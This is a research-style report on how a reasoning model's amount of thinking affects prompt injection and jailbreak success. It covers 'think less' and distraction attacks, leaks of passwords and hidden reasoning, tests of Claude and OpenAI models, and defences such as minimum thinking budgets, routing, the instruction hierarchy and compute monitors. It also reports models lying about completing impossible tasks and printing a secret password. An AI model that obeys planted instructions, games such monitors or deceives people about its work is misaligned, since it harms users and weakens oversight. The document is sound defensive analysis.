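They replayed each episode up to the step where the agent first saw the planted instruction, then let the agent finish it several times, usually eight times without thinking and four with it. If the agent always obeys in some situations and never in others, the situation determines the outcome as soon as the agent reads the instruction, whereas mixed results from the same situation mean that something later affects the outcome.

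They express this as the read-time share, V:

V = variance of p across situations ÷ m(1 − m)

Here p is the rate at which the agent obeys the planted instruction in a given situation, and m is its overall rate. V is 1 if the agent always responds the same way to a given situation, and 0 if it obeys at the same rate in every situation. For example, an agent that obeys 90% of the time in half the situations and 10% of the time in the other half has a V of 0.16 ÷ 0.25, or 0.64. With rates of 98% and 2%, V is 0.92.

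Those two examples are close to what Jia and colleagues measured for Qwen3-8B with thinking on and off.

| Agent and test | V, thinking off | V, thinking on | Attack success, off | Attack success, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B, all four settings | 0.91 | 0.62 | 42% | 32% |
| Qwen3-14B, banking | 0.81 | 0.64 | 94% | 69% |
| Nemotron-Nano-8B, banking | 0.53 | 0.30 | 6% | 51% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash, banking | 0.43 | 0.25 | 44% | 66% |
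| SmolLM3-3B, banking and messages | 0.25 | 0.25 | 13% | 12% |

For Qwen3-8B, the 95% confidence interval for the drop in V is 0.22 to 0.38. The drops for Qwen3-14B and Gemini were statistically significant only under AgentDojo's own, stricter definition of a successful attack. SmolLM3-3B behaved erratically in both modes, so it made no early decision that thinking could move.

V could fall simply because thinking makes an agent more random. To test this, Jia and colleagues ran Qwen3-8B without thinking but with the more random token selection it normally uses when thinking, and V barely changed. They also cut the reasoning off at different points and had the agent continue four times from each cut. In banking, the outcome was settled gradually as the agent wrote. The first 30% of the reasoning settled 36% of what was still undecided at the moment of reading, the first half settled 55%, and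 the first 70% settled 62%.

This second test was narrower than the first. It covered only situations with mixed outcomes, 32 to 39 for each combination of model and setting, and Jia and colleagues added it after seeing their first results. It shows that what the agent had written so far influenced the outcome, but not that the text fully explains why. In the first half of its reasoning in one run, the agent looked for last month's bill and never mentioned a password. It then followed the planted instruction to change the account password, both in that run and in all four continuations from its midpoint.

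The effect of thinking also depended on the kind of injection. In banking, thinking lowered V by 0.25 when the planted text posed as a message from the user, but by only 0.06 when it openly told the agent to ignore its earlier instructions. The agent reasoned for about as long in both cases, so length alone can't explain the difference. Jia and colleagues suggest that the agent has more to weigh when the planted text looks like a second legitimate request, but they haven't tested that explanation directly.

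### Whether the findings conflict

The conclusions sound opposed, but much of the gap comes from how each team measured. Ri and colleagues' figure of 0.2 describes what is still open after a fifth of the reasoning, while Jia and colleagues start counting at the moment of reading. The banking results for Qwen3-8B can be put on Ri and colleagues' scale. With thinking on, the agent obeyed 38% of the time. The moment of reading fixed 66% of the variance in outcomes, and by 30% of the way through the reasoning the fixed share had risen to 78%. What remained open is then

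- at the moment of reading: 4 × 0.34 × 0.38 × 0.62 ≈ 0.32
- after 30% of the reasoning: 4 × 0.22 × 0.38 × 0.62 ≈ 0.21

The second figure is very close to Ri and colleagues' upper limit. The conversion is rough because the tasks and resampling methods differ, but it suggests that both teams saw outcomes that were mostly, but not entirely, settled early. Ri and colleagues emphasised how much was settled early, while Jia and colleagues emphasised how much was still open.

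The direction of the effect still differs between the two studies. In Qwen3-8B, which both teams tested, thinking made the model more likely to answer harmful requests but less likely to obey planted instructions, so differences between models can't be the whole explanation. The tasks probably matter, because a model may recognise a plainly harmful request immediately, whereas an agent that finds a planted instruction has to work out who wrote it and whether it serves the user's task.

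Neither study provides much evidence about the largest models. Ri and colleagues' four main models have between 7 and 20 billion parameters, and the open models in the table above have between 3 and 14 billion. *Reasoning Theater* (Boppana, Ma and colleagues, 2026) compared models from 1.5 to 671 billion parameters. On general-knowledge questions, a probe at the start of the reasoning could predict the final answer much more accurately in the largest model than in smaller ones. On graduate-level science questions, however, even the largest model's answer was close to unpredictable at first and became easier to predict as it reasoned. By analogy, a larger model might decide how to handle a plainly harmful request sooner but still need its reasoning for a disguised one. Nobody seems to have tested this.

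When a model commits to a decision may depend as much on its training as on its size. *Why2Speak* (2026) studied a model that decides whether to intervene. In a version that answered directly, a probe could predict the choice before the model generated anything (AUROC 0.997). In a version trained to reason first, the choice became readable only towards the end of the reasoning. This was not a safety task, but it shows that early commitment isn't a fixed property of language models.

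Both studies also used attacks written in advance. A real attacker can keep trying prompts until one is close to the line between refusal and compliance, where chance and a little extra reasoning matter most. Averages over a fixed set of prompts could therefore understate how much shortening the thinking would help or hurt an adaptive attacker.

### What each account predicts for an attack

If models decide early whether to comply, a "think less" attack should have little effect on how they respond to plainly harmful requests. Removing the last four-fifths of the reasoning would rarely change the outcome, and removing all of it would change the majority outcome for at most 30% of prompts. On three of Ri and colleagues' four models, those changes would tend to make the model safer. If such an attack did succeed, the cause would more likely be its wording than the shorter reasoning, because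 the wording could affect how the model processes the request before thinking starts.

If Jia and colleagues are right, cutting reasoning short should have larger effects on agents that have to choose between conflicting instructions, with the direction depending on the model. On banking tasks, turning off thinking would raise the attack success rate from 38% to 60% for Qwen3-8B but lower it from 51% to 6% for Nemotron-Nano-8B. The effect of a partial cut is harder to predict. The agents went on to finish their reasoning after each cut, including the one at 30%, so the results don't show what they would do if forced to act at that point.

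In OpenAI's original "think less" experiment, the model had to ignore instructions inside a marked span, which makes the task more like these injections than like a harmful request. Shortening the reasoning could well have contributed to that attack's success, even if models decide early whether to refuse ordinary harmful requests.

A model trained with deliberative alignment should be most vulnerable when it has reasoned enough to understand a disguised request but not enough to apply the rule against it. This fits Fu and colleagues' finding that gpt-oss-20b, at low effort, usually pieced a scattered request together without recognising the harm. However, they changed the effort setting rather than interrupting the reasoning. A more direct test would force the same model to answer at several points in its reasoning, using plain and disguised versions of the same requests. If this explanation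 is right, harmful answers to the disguised versions should peak soon after the model works out what they mean, with no such peak for the plain versions.

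## When longer thinking helps the attacker

In Jia and colleagues' banking test, Nemotron-Nano-8B, a small open model, was much easier to hijack when it used thinking. Some attacks on OpenAI's and Anthropic's commercial models have also worked better when the model thought for longer. In such cases, an attacker has no use for a "think less" attack and might even want the model to think more.

### Nerd sniping

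"Nerd sniping" is slang for distracting a clever person with a puzzle they can't leave alone. Zaremba and colleagues use the term when a reasoning model thinks for much longer than usual for a task of that difficulty. They suggest that the model is stuck in unproductive loops.

Even at the same requested level of compute, the model's actual compute varied from run to run. At every requested level except the lowest, attacks succeeded more often in the longest 5% of runs than in runs of median length.

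Nobody deliberately made these runs long. In a nerd sniping attack, someone gives the model an absorbing problem so that it spends its compute on that instead of on its rules. This attack is still mostly a hypothesis, but there is some sign that it could work. Zaremba and colleagues' automated attacker sometimes found what they call a distraction attack, which could make the model use an abnormally large amount of compute. They give no separate success rate for these attacks.

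Newer models can get into loops during ordinary work. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 includes informal feedback from people who tried the model before its release. Staff reported that it sometimes kept reconsidering its answer or repeating checks, especially at higher effort. Some outside users found that it performed worse at higher effort. Anthropic notes that its measurements didn't confirm all of these impressions.

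### How the average can still improve

Zaremba and colleagues also found that, on many of their tasks, attacks succeeded less often as the requested compute increased. Both findings can be true because raising the requested level affects every run, while the longest 5% of runs at a given level are a small and unusual group. These invented figures show both patterns.

| Requested compute | Success in the longest 5% of runs | Success in all other runs | Overall success |
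|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 40% | 30% | 30.5% |
| High | 25% | 10% | 10.8% |

The provider should still choose the high level, although the longest runs are the most vulnerable at both levels. Even if every attack on the longest 5% of runs succeeded at the high level, the overall attack success rate would be 14.5%, less than half the rate at the low level.

The finding also doesn't show that the extra thinking caused the extra failures. Hard problems take longer, and in the same maths tests the models tended to do worst when the user's problem was hard. Zaremba and colleagues define nerd sniping relative to a task's difficulty, but they say their comparison held only the requested compute fixed. The longest 5% of runs may therefore include a disproportionate number of hard problems.

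A successful attack can also lengthen the thinking. For example, a model that pursues the times-seven goal has to do an extra multiplication after solving the user's problem.

The cause matters to a provider considering a cap on thinking. If the loops themselves make the model more vulnerable, stopping the longest runs early should prevent some attacks from succeeding. If those runs are long because the problems are hard, a cap would give the model less time to solve them. A provider could find out by stopping a random half of the unusually long runs and comparing attack success rates between the two halves. Zaremba and colleagues don't report such an experiment.

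### When the attacker can read the reasoning

Wu and colleagues found that longer thinking made open models better at ignoring planted instructions in tests that scored only the final answer. They then scored the reasoning instead, counting any forbidden text in it as a failure regardless of the final answer. This matters when an attacker can read the reasoning. Open models expose it, as did some commercial services at the time, including xAI's Grok, but OpenAI, Anthropic and Google commonly hid it.

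By this measure, the models were much less robust when they thought for longer. In the prompt injection test, the robustness of R1-Qwen-14B, an open model from DeepSeek's R1 series, fell from about 90% with a budget of 100 thinking tokens to under 20% with 16,000. Its robustness to prompt extraction, where the attacker tries to get a secret key from the system prompt, fell by roughly 60%. The models' robustness to harmful requests fell less, by 20–40%. Wu and colleagues call this pattern an inverse scaling law.

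The paper explains this with a short probability argument. Let E(L) be the event that at least one forbidden token appears among the first L tokens of the reasoning. If a forbidden token appears in the first 100 tokens, it also appears in the first 101, so the probability of E(L) cannot fall as L grows.

To get an actual number, suppose that at every step the next token has at least a probability p of being forbidden, whatever the model has written so far. The chance of avoiding a forbidden token at any one step is then at most 1 − p. The chance of avoiding one at all L steps is at most (1 − p) multiplied by itself L times, so

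Pr[E(L)] ≥ 1 − (1 − p)^L

If p is 0.0001, or one in ten thousand, the bound grows as follows.

| Thinking tokens | Minimum chance of a forbidden token |
|---|---|
| 100 | 1.0% |
| 1,000 | 9.5% |
| 4,000 | 33.0% |
| 16,000 | 79.8% |

If a test counts forbidden text anywhere in the reasoning, continuing the same reasoning can only leave the result unchanged or make it worse. This first part of the argument holds however the model behaves, so the inverse scaling law is less surprising than it sounds. The experiment also shows how steep the decline was.

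The second part depends on p, a minimum risk that stays constant at every step, but in reality the risk will vary a great deal. A model doing arithmetic has almost no chance of revealing a secret key, while one that has begun to quote its instructions may be a few words away from doing so. The formula also treats a single token as forbidden, although a key usually takes several tokens and whether a word is harmful can depend on the words around it.

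The R1-Qwen-14B results show that the risk per token can be far from constant. The model failed about 10% of the time within 100 tokens. If each later group of 100 tokens had carried the same risk, the chance of reaching 16,000 tokens without failing would have been 0.9^160, or about one in 20 million. The model actually did so nearly 20% of the time. Setting p to 0.0001 gives about the right result at 16,000 tokens but predicts a failure rate of only 1% at 100. The two measurements imply that the average risk per token was roughly ten times higher in the first 100 tokens than afterwards.

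One possible reason is that models often begin by restating the prompt, including the part they should ignore. Another is that prompts differ. If some nearly always produce forbidden text early, the runs that remain will mostly involve prompts that seldom produce it. Both explanations are consistent with the bound, which requires only a minimum risk, but both make the formula a poor guide to how much an attacker gains from each extra page of reasoning.

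### When forbidden text does harm

Forbidden text in the reasoning isn't always a real harm, as Wu and colleagues acknowledge. It depends on what the attacker wants.

In a prompt injection, the attacker usually wants to change the model's answer or actions. A model that quotes a planted instruction in its reasoning and then rejects it has resisted the attack, but a test that searches the reasoning may count this as a failure. For example, searching the reasoning for "42" would have recorded a successful attack in the OpenAI transcript where the model considered answering 42 but then got the sum right. The steepest drop that Wu and colleagues describe, from about 90% to under 20%, therefore comes from the test where forbidden text in the reasoning matters least.

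In prompt extraction, by contrast, a secret key is exposed once it appears anywhere the attacker can read, even if the final answer is a refusal. Harmful requests fall in between. A model might write out detailed instructions in its reasoning before refusing to give them, which would be a serious failure if users could see the reasoning. It might also just name the harm to be avoided.

Hiding the reasoning prevents most of these leaks, but some risks remain. Some models can use tools while they reason, and a tool call can do damage before the model answers. Wu and colleagues tested this by telling open models that they could make such calls in their reasoning, then exposing them to prompt injections. The robustness of one model, Phi-4-reasoning, fell from 100% with 100 thinking tokens to about 87% with 8,000. Part of that fall is probably because 100 tokens leave little room for a tool call.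 Wu and colleagues simulated the calls because the models had no built-in ability to make them, and present the test as preliminary evidence.

Attackers can sometimes extract hidden reasoning too. In a public competition run by the security company Gray Swan, participants tried to make o1-preview and o1-mini reveal theirs. Wu and colleagues report that participants succeeded at least ten times against each model in fewer than 8,000 attempts. Even this low success rate can matter, because an attacker looking for a password may need to succeed only once.

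So the best tactic against a given model can depend on whether the product displays its reasoning. An attacker who wants a secret key may benefit from making the model think less if the reasoning is hidden, but would probably do better to let it keep thinking if the reasoning is displayed.

### Claude models with thinking on and off

Tests with fixed budgets on small open models may be a poor guide to commercial products. Anthropic's system card for Opus 5 has a more direct comparison, with success rates for prompt injections against three Claude models with thinking on and off. The figures below are for the models without the safeguards Anthropic adds in its products. They show the share of attempts that succeeded, followed by the number of scenarios in which at least one attempt succeeded.

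| Task | Model | Thinking on | Thinking off |
|---|---|---|---|
| Coding | Opus 4.8 | 7.03% (23 of 40) | 17.44% (38 of 40) |
| Coding | Sonnet 5 | 0.31% (7 of 40) | 0.29% (6 of 40) |
| Coding | Opus 5 | 0.56% (13 of 40) | 0.41% (8 of 40) |
| Computer use | Opus 4.8 | 7.14% (7 of 14) | 6.21% (9 of 14) |
| Computer use | Sonnet 5 | 2.25% (4 of 14) | 6.04% (7 of 14) |
| Computer use | Opus 5 | 0.54% (1 of 14) | 0.39% (1 of 14) |
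| Browsing | Opus 4.8 | 31.5% (81 of 129) | 17.8% (60 of 129) |
| Browsing | Sonnet 5 | 0.93% (9 of 129) | 1.01% (7 of 129) |
| Browsing | Opus 5 | 3.70% (11 of 129) | 4.30% (15 of 129) |

Measured by the share of attempts that succeeded, thinking helped the attacker in five of the nine comparisons and hindered the attacker in four. Most of the differences are tiny. In the browsing test, for example, turning off Sonnet 5's thinking produced about one extra success in 1,290 attempts, even though attacks succeeded in fewer scenarios. In the computer-use test, all the successful attacks on Opus 5 in each thinking mode came from one scenario.

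Opus 4.8 shows by far the clearest differences. With thinking on, attacks succeeded less than half as often in the coding test but nearly twice as often in the browsing test. Neither result is likely to be due to chance. Even when we count scenarios instead of attempts, the gap is more than four standard errors for coding and about 2.7 for browsing, treating the scenarios as independent. By the same measure, Sonnet 5's gap in the computer-use test is only about 1.2 standard errors.

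Anthropic doesn't explain why Opus 4.8's results reversed. The kind of task may be responsible, but the attackers differed as well:

- For coding, Anthropic used Shade, an automated attacker from Gray Swan. It had improved its attacks on the same 40 scenarios using earlier models, and it then made 200 attempts per scenario on the newer ones.
- For computer use, in which a model operates a graphical interface, Shade optimised its attacks directly against the 14 test cases. It again had 200 attempts at each.
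- For browsing, Anthropic used attacks by professional red-teamers in 129 environments, with ten attempts at each.

These attackers all adapted in some way, but Anthropic doesn't describe adapting the attacks separately to each thinking mode. If the red-teamers developed their browsing attacks mainly against models that were thinking, the attacks might have worked less well with thinking off only because nobody had refined them for that mode. A fairer test would give two groups of attackers equal time with Opus 4.8, one with thinking on and the other with thinking off, then try each group's attacks in both modes.

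The table compares how often the same kind of attacker succeeded against the same model with thinking on and off. An attacker who could turn off Opus 4.8's thinking would have raised the success rate by about ten percentage points in the coding test but lowered it by almost 14 in the browsing test. For Opus 5, the rate would have changed by at most 0.6 points in any of the three tests. A real attacker might also shorten the thinking without turning it off, which these tests don't cover.

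The differences between tasks can be much larger. Citing the February 2026 system card for Claude Opus 4.6, VentureBeat reported that none of 200 attempts succeeded in a constrained coding environment. When the model operated a graphical interface with extended thinking on, a single attempt succeeded 17.8% of the time, and the rate reached 78.6% by the 200th attempt. These figures don't show whether thinking helped or hurt, because they don't include the same interface test with thinking off.

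The number of vulnerable scenarios matters alongside the share of successful attempts. If every attempt had an independent 17.8% chance of success, the formula from the previous section would give an attacker an 86% chance of succeeding within ten tries. The actual rate was still below 86% after 200 tries. Evidently, attempts succeeded easily in some scenarios and almost never in others. An attacker who could find the easy scenarios would do better than the average suggests, whatever the thinking mode.

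Replacing the model also made more difference than changing its thinking mode. With thinking on, moving from Opus 4.8 to Opus 5 reduced the attack success rate in browsing from 31.5% to 3.70%. Opus 5.5 did about as well as Opus 5 or better on every prompt injection test in Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Opus 5.5. Developers can't turn off thinking on Opus 5.5, so outsiders can't compare its results with thinking on and off.

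Anthropic's tests of deliberate misuse are less helpful here. Anthropic gave its models 112 harmful computer tasks, such as collecting data for surveillance, and Opus 5 refused 93.75% of them. That figure averages the results with and without thinking, so it doesn't show whether thinking changed the refusal rate.

### A jailbreak that worked better with reasoning on

In the summer of 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models, with some safeguards relaxed. OpenAI (2025) reported that Anthropic's Claude models did better on one jailbreak test with reasoning disabled.

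In the test, each model had to act as a maths tutor who guides students without giving away the answer. It then faced a series of prompts designed to make it reveal the answer. Claude Sonnet 4 without reasoning did extremely well and beat Claude Opus 4 with reasoning by a wide margin. These are different models, so the gap could come from their training rather than the reasoning. OpenAI's own reasoning models, o3 and o4-mini, also did very well.

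Reasoning may hurt because a plausible excuse gives the model an argument to consider, and the model may decide that the argument is a good one. Far-fetched excuses failed against every model, while the most effective prompts were believable and often suggested authority or urgency. The hardest one to resist was calm and matter-of-fact, and it fooled all but one model. OpenAI noticed that o3 sometimes accepted appeals to authority or kindness as valid reasons to override its instructions. Sonnet 4 resisted those but was more likely to accept a claim that the tutoring rules had changed. Sonnet 4 had its reasoning off in the result OpenAI highlighted, so a model evidently doesn't need long reasoning to fall for an excuse.

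The test used a set of written prompts, and OpenAI doesn't say it tailored them to each reasoning mode. The company also warns against drawing sweeping conclusions from the exercise, since it knew its own models much better than Anthropic's. Its broader jailbreak benchmark gave a more conventional result: the reasoning models from both companies were more robust than GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which don't reason before they answer. That comparison also mixes the effect of reasoning with other differences between models.

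Good reasoning doesn't guarantee a safe answer either. In another of the tests, a user tried to trick Opus 4 into revealing a password. The model recognised the trick and concluded in its reasoning that it shouldn't disclose anything, but its answer printed the password while explaining that the user's input didn't match it. More time to think would not obviously have helped, because the model had already reached the right conclusion.

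The exercise did compare one model, Opus 4, with and without reasoning. OpenAI put models through 13 simulated tasks that tempted them to act against their instructions or lie about what they had done, for example by claiming to have finished an impossible programming task. It ran each task 100 times. Opus 4 misbehaved more with reasoning than without. However, there was no outside attacker, and the testers had developed nearly all of the tasks to catch OpenAI's smaller reasoning models. Two other reasoning models, o3 and Sonnet 4, misbehaved least overall, and OpenAI found no consistent difference between models that reason and models that don't.

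## Preventing and detecting cuts in thinking

Thinking made Claude Opus 4.8 harder to attack in Anthropic's coding test but easier to attack in its browsing test, so a provider should check whether thinking makes the model safer on a given task before protecting that thinking from cuts. Where thinking does help, as it often has against planted instructions, a provider has four main ways to stop an attacker from reducing it. Nobody appears to have published a trial of any of them against a "think less" prompt, so the last column of the table below gives the nearest evidence.

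| Defence | Route it closes | Main cost | Nearest published evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort setting outside the prompt | Mode switches written in text | Very little | OpenAI's o1 experiment, in which text shortened the thinking anyway |
| Minimum thinking before risky actions | Early stopping, whoever wrote the text | Tokens and delay on each such action | Fixed thinking budgets on open models |
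| More compute for high-stakes requests | Fast modes and routers | Slow answers, including on false alarms | General tests of reasoning models |
| Training models to treat untrusted text as information | Third-party content | Slightly worse chat answers | A trial on GPT-5-Mini with other kinds of instruction |

### An effort setting that text can't change

When a developer's software calls an OpenAI model, it sends the effort setting in a field separate from the prompt, so a web page that contains the words "reasoning effort: none" doesn't change that field. The open gpt-oss models take the setting from the prompt itself, so whoever runs them has to filter out text that imitates it.

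According to OpenAI's *Using GPT-6*, an application can still change the field during a conversation, raising the effort for difficult work or lowering it for routine follow-ups. The new level applies until the application changes it again. If the application asks a model to decide which follow-ups are routine, text in the conversation can influence the answer, and one wrong decision reduces the effort on every later step. A fixed rule would be safer, such as never lowering the effort after an agent has opened an outside page.

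Some models also have a minimum reasoning effort. GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.1 Sol can't be set below "low", while GPT-6.1 Terra and GPT-6 Luna still accept "none". Even the "low" setting can allow very little thinking. At that setting, GPT-6.2 Astra averaged only 14 thinking tokens on the easy questions in *Humanity's First Exam*.

This defence is easy to apply and developers have little reason not to use it, but it protects only the effort they *request*. Zaremba and colleagues controlled the requested compute throughout their experiment, and the "think less" prompt still shortened o1-mini's reasoning. A line urging speed in an ordinary project file, such as AGENTS.md, which holds standing instructions for coding agents, might also shorten an agent's thinking at any effort setting. OpenAI warns that GPT-6 Astra can be more sensitive to instructions in such files and strongly recommends auditing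 them.

### A minimum before risky actions

A provider can also have the software that runs the model enforce a minimum number of thinking tokens through budget forcing. A developer without that control can delay the agent's action and run another round of reasoning at higher effort.

It makes sense to tie the minimum to the action, because software can recognise a call to a payment tool even when the surrounding text looks harmless. The agent that was buying train tickets when it read an instruction on a web page not to deliberate could still skim timetables with no minimum. Before it could pay, the software would make it use at least 1,000 tokens to compare the basket with the user's request. If 2 of its 40 steps are risky, the minimum adds at most 2,000 tokens, compared with up to 40,000 if it applied to every step.

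However, a check immediately before payment may come too late. In Jia and colleagues' banking tests, the agent's decision to obey a planted instruction formed gradually as it reasoned. An agent that has already decided to buy the insurance might spend its 1,000 tokens justifying the purchase. Starting the minimum at the first step after the agent reads outside text would use more tokens, but the agent's decision would be less settled at that point.

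The closest evidence suggests that forcing a model to reason for longer may help against prompt injection. Larger forced reasoning budgets made QwQ-32B better at ignoring hidden instructions, although those prompts included no attempt to shorten its reasoning. The approach is less promising for plainly harmful requests, since Ri and colleagues found that pushing models past their natural stopping point changed little.

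OpenAI already singles out risky actions so that its model can ask the user to confirm them. It trained GPT-5.6 to follow a policy on when to ask for confirmation while operating a computer. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026) explains that the policy is in the system message so that the company can update it quickly. Asking for confirmation interrupts the user instead of using more tokens, and it brings in a person who hasn't received the web page's instruction to hurry. But the model has to recognise that an action needs confirmation, and it may fail to do so when its reasoning is cut short, so a check in the software around the model would be more dependable.

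### More compute when the stakes are high

A provider can change the amount of thinking from one request to the next, and Zaremba and colleagues suggest using more of it to reason about safety in high-stakes settings. This needn't be expensive. If a provider paid the higher of Sun and colleagues' two average costs for GPT-5.6 Sol on 2% of requests and the lower on the rest, the average cost would be

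0.98 × $0.27 + 0.02 × $1.24 ≈ $0.289

which is about 7% more than using the cheap setting for everything. Paying the higher price on every request would cost 4.6 times as much.

OpenAI adopted a version of this policy in 2025. On September 2, OpenAI's *Building more helpful ChatGPT experiences for everyone* (2025) announced that ChatGPT would soon send some sensitive conversations, such as those showing signs of acute distress, to a reasoning model like GPT-5-thinking, whichever model the person had chosen. OpenAI explained that its reasoning models, trained with deliberative alignment, followed safety guidelines more consistently and better resisted adversarial prompts.

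OpenAI had begun testing the new routing by the end of the month. Nick Turley, the head of ChatGPT, said in a statement reproduced by Willison (2025) that the system chose a model separately for each message and switched away from the default only temporarily. ChatGPT would tell users which model was active if they asked. Turley was responding to what he called "strong reactions" from users, so overriding people's choice of model evidently upsets some of them, in addition to raising computing costs.

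OpenAI doesn't appear to have published a trial of the routing. *Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations* reported a 65–80% reduction in responses that fell short of the behaviour OpenAI wanted, but credited this to an update of the default model. It listed the re-routing as a separate measure and gave no figure for its effect. A useful trial would take messages that triggered the router, send a random half of them to the reasoning model, and have clinicians grade all the answers without knowing which model wrote each one.

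Overriding the chosen model would also stop an attacker from picking a fast mode, but only if the system notices that the stakes are high. Attackers try to hide this, while people in distress often show signs of it. In Fu and colleagues' study, low effort was most dangerous when the harmful purpose was scattered through a long document. A quick classifier that decides how much compute to allocate could easily miss such requests too.

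A provider can partly avoid this problem by judging the stakes from what the model can do. An agent with access to a bank account should get more thinking than a chatbot with no tools, however the prompt is worded. A user's account history is another possible signal. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra so that it can refuse more dual-use requests from users flagged as potentially high risk, according to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026). The same flag could also raise the amount of thinking. If a router still decides from the prompt's text, it needs its own protection, such as the RerouteGuard classifier.

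### Treating untrusted instructions as information

The other three defences limit what a planted instruction can do, while training can teach the model not to follow it. In what OpenAI calls the instruction hierarchy, system messages rank highest, followed by developer messages, user messages, and the output of tools, including web pages. *Where Instruction Hierarchy Breaks* (2026) describes prompt injection as a special case of a model failing to follow this order.

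OpenAI researchers Guo, Ceron Uribe and colleagues (2026), in *IH-Challenge*, state the rule precisely. Start with B₀, the set of all possible responses, and go through the roles from highest to lowest. If Cᵢ is the set of responses that role i's instructions allow, then

- Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁ ∩ Cᵢ, if any response satisfies both
- Bᵢ = Bᵢ₋₁, otherwise

Suppose the system message forbids revealing a PIN and the user asks for it. No response satisfies both, so the model ignores the user's request.

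Read literally, this rule wouldn't stop many "think less" attacks. Suppose a user asks for the cheapest ticket, and a web page tells the agent to choose without deliberating. The agent can do both, so there is no conflict and the page's instruction stands. The rule also covers only responses, and the length of the reasoning isn't part of the response. To stop these attacks under this rule, a developer has to create the conflict, for example with a system message that forbids outside text from influencing how carefully the model thinks. A stricter rule could treat nothing in a tool's output as an instruction, but that would inconvenience someone who asks a coding agent to follow the installation steps on a web page.

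Guo and colleagues trained GPT-5-Mini on ordinary conflicts between high-priority and low-priority instructions. Each task had a simple high-priority instruction, such as including the word "kiwi", and a short program to check whether the response obeyed it. A second language model, without safety training, wrote the conflicting low-priority message. It tested drafts on GPT-5-Mini and revised them until it ran out of attempts. Some tasks contained harmless requests made to look forbidden, so that GPT-5-Mini couldn't score well by refusing everything.

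| Measure | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Robustness, average of 16 benchmarks | 84.1% | 94.1% |
| Robustness to adaptive human red-teamers | 63.8% | 88.2% |
| Unsafe behaviour, with a safety policy in the system prompt | 6.6% | 0.7% |
| Graduate-level science questions | 83% | 83% |
| Chat answers preferred to o1's | 71% | 66% |
| User preference score | 0.46 | 0.40 |

The improvement against people who could adapt their attacks is especially valuable, because a model can easily learn to resist only the attacks it trained on. Chat quality drops slightly, but enough to matter to a company with a popular chatbot.

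None of the task types Guo and colleagues list concerns how long the model thinks. Adding one would be fairly easy, but the choice of reward matters. If the checking program based the reward on the number of thinking tokens, the model could learn to pad its reasoning whenever it was told to hurry. It would be better to pair the instruction to hurry with a problem that the model solves only when it thinks properly, and reward the correct answer.

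Models are also worse at ignoring conflicting instructions from tools than from users. In *IH-Benchmark*, McCauley, Kan and Martin (2026) found that models followed the system message over a conflicting user message 84.6% of the time on average, but followed the user over a conflicting tool output only 69.6% of the time. Several models resisted instructions to take unauthorised actions more reliably than instructions to change the language or factual content of a response. A planted request to hurry doesn't ask for an unauthorised action either, so models may well find it harder to resist too.

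Newer models do much better against known attacks. On OpenAI's test of injections in search results and function calls, GPT-5.1 Thinking scored 0.423 out of 1 and GPT-5.6 Terra scored 0.946. But the automated attacker in *Climbing the Hill* succeeded in almost a fifth of single attempts against Terra. The two tests use different tasks, but the gap between their results is a reason not to rely on this training alone.

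### Setting the threshold

Zaremba and colleagues point out that a monitor can help defend against "think less" attacks by flagging unusually low compute use. The provider has the token count even when it hides the reasoning from everyone else, and it has the count as soon as the thinking ends, before the agent pays for anything.

"Unusually small" has to mean small for a request of that difficulty. The invented figures below compare a single threshold of 200 tokens with thresholds that depend on the request.

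| Request | Typical thinking | Shortest 5% | This time | Flag below 200 | Flag in shortest 5% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Name a capital city | 30 tokens | Under 5 | 25 | Yes | No |
| Check a rental contract | 4,000 tokens | Under 1,500 | 600 | No | Yes |

The single threshold flags a normal answer about a capital city and misses a contract check with 85% less thinking than usual. A lower threshold would miss more attacks, and a higher one would flag nearly every easy question.

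The threshold also has to depend on the model and the effort setting, because two models can think very different amounts at the same setting. Product changes make detection harder too. When OpenAI accidentally reduced ChatGPT's Extended thinking time in January 2026, a monitor with fixed thresholds would probably have flagged many innocent requests. A monitor that updated its thresholds every week would soon have treated the shorter thinking as normal, but it would do the same for an attack that became common enough.

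Estimating a request's difficulty is the hard part. If the monitor bases its estimate on the whole prompt, text that makes a hard request look easy can both shorten the thinking and lower the threshold for flagging it, so no flag appears. If the attack comes from a web page, the monitor can avoid this by estimating difficulty from the user's request alone, which the page's author didn't write. This doesn't work when the user is the attacker, because the attacker wrote the request.

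### What a flag is worth

Even a good threshold produces mostly false alarms, because attacks are rare. Suppose that 1 request in 10,000 is a "think less" attack, that 90% of attacks fall among the shortest 5% of requests for their difficulty, and that the monitor flags all of that 5%. Out of a million requests:

- 100 are attacks, and the monitor flags 90 of them
- 50,000 requests get a flag, of which 49,910 are harmless

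The share of flags that are attacks is 90 ÷ 50,000, or 0.18%. In general it is

share of flags that are attacks = (attack rate × share of attacks flagged) ÷ share of requests flagged

Catching every attack would raise the share of correct flags only to 0.2%. For half the flags to be correct while still catching 90% of attacks, the monitor could flag only 180 requests in a million. That seems unrealistic, because the length of a model's reasoning varies a lot from run to run even without an attack.

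Blocking every flagged request would therefore turn away about 555 harmless requests for each attack it stopped. Flags are much better used to trigger a second check. A flagged request is 18 times as likely as an average one to be an attack, and the provider can afford to recheck the 5% of its traffic that is flagged. If a second check costs as much as an average request, this adds about 5% to the bill.

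The check could be another run with a minimum amount of thinking, or a separate model that looks for planted instructions. If it recognises 90% of the flagged attacks and wrongly picks out 1% of the harmless requests, its results will include 81 attacks and about 499 harmless requests, so roughly 14% of them are attacks. That may be enough to justify asking the user to confirm a payment, but probably not closing an account. The calculation also assumes that wording that works on the first run doesn't work on the second check, so the check should preferably use a different model or leave out the untrusted text.

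The UK AI Security Institute's *Technical primer* (2026) notes that monitoring can trigger either automated safeguards or human review. At ChatGPT's scale, the first response would have to be automated. A billion weekly users making one request each would produce 50 million flags a week, and 580,000 cases would remain after the second check.

Patterns across requests are more informative than single flags. In this example, an attacker who makes 20 attempts would get about 18 flags, while an ordinary user making 20 requests would get one on average. The chance of an ordinary user getting ten or more would be about one in 90 million if flags on harmless requests were independent, but the real chance is much higher because some people always ask for quick answers. For prompt injections, counting flags by web page would make more sense than counting them by user, since many different visitors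 would read the same malicious page.

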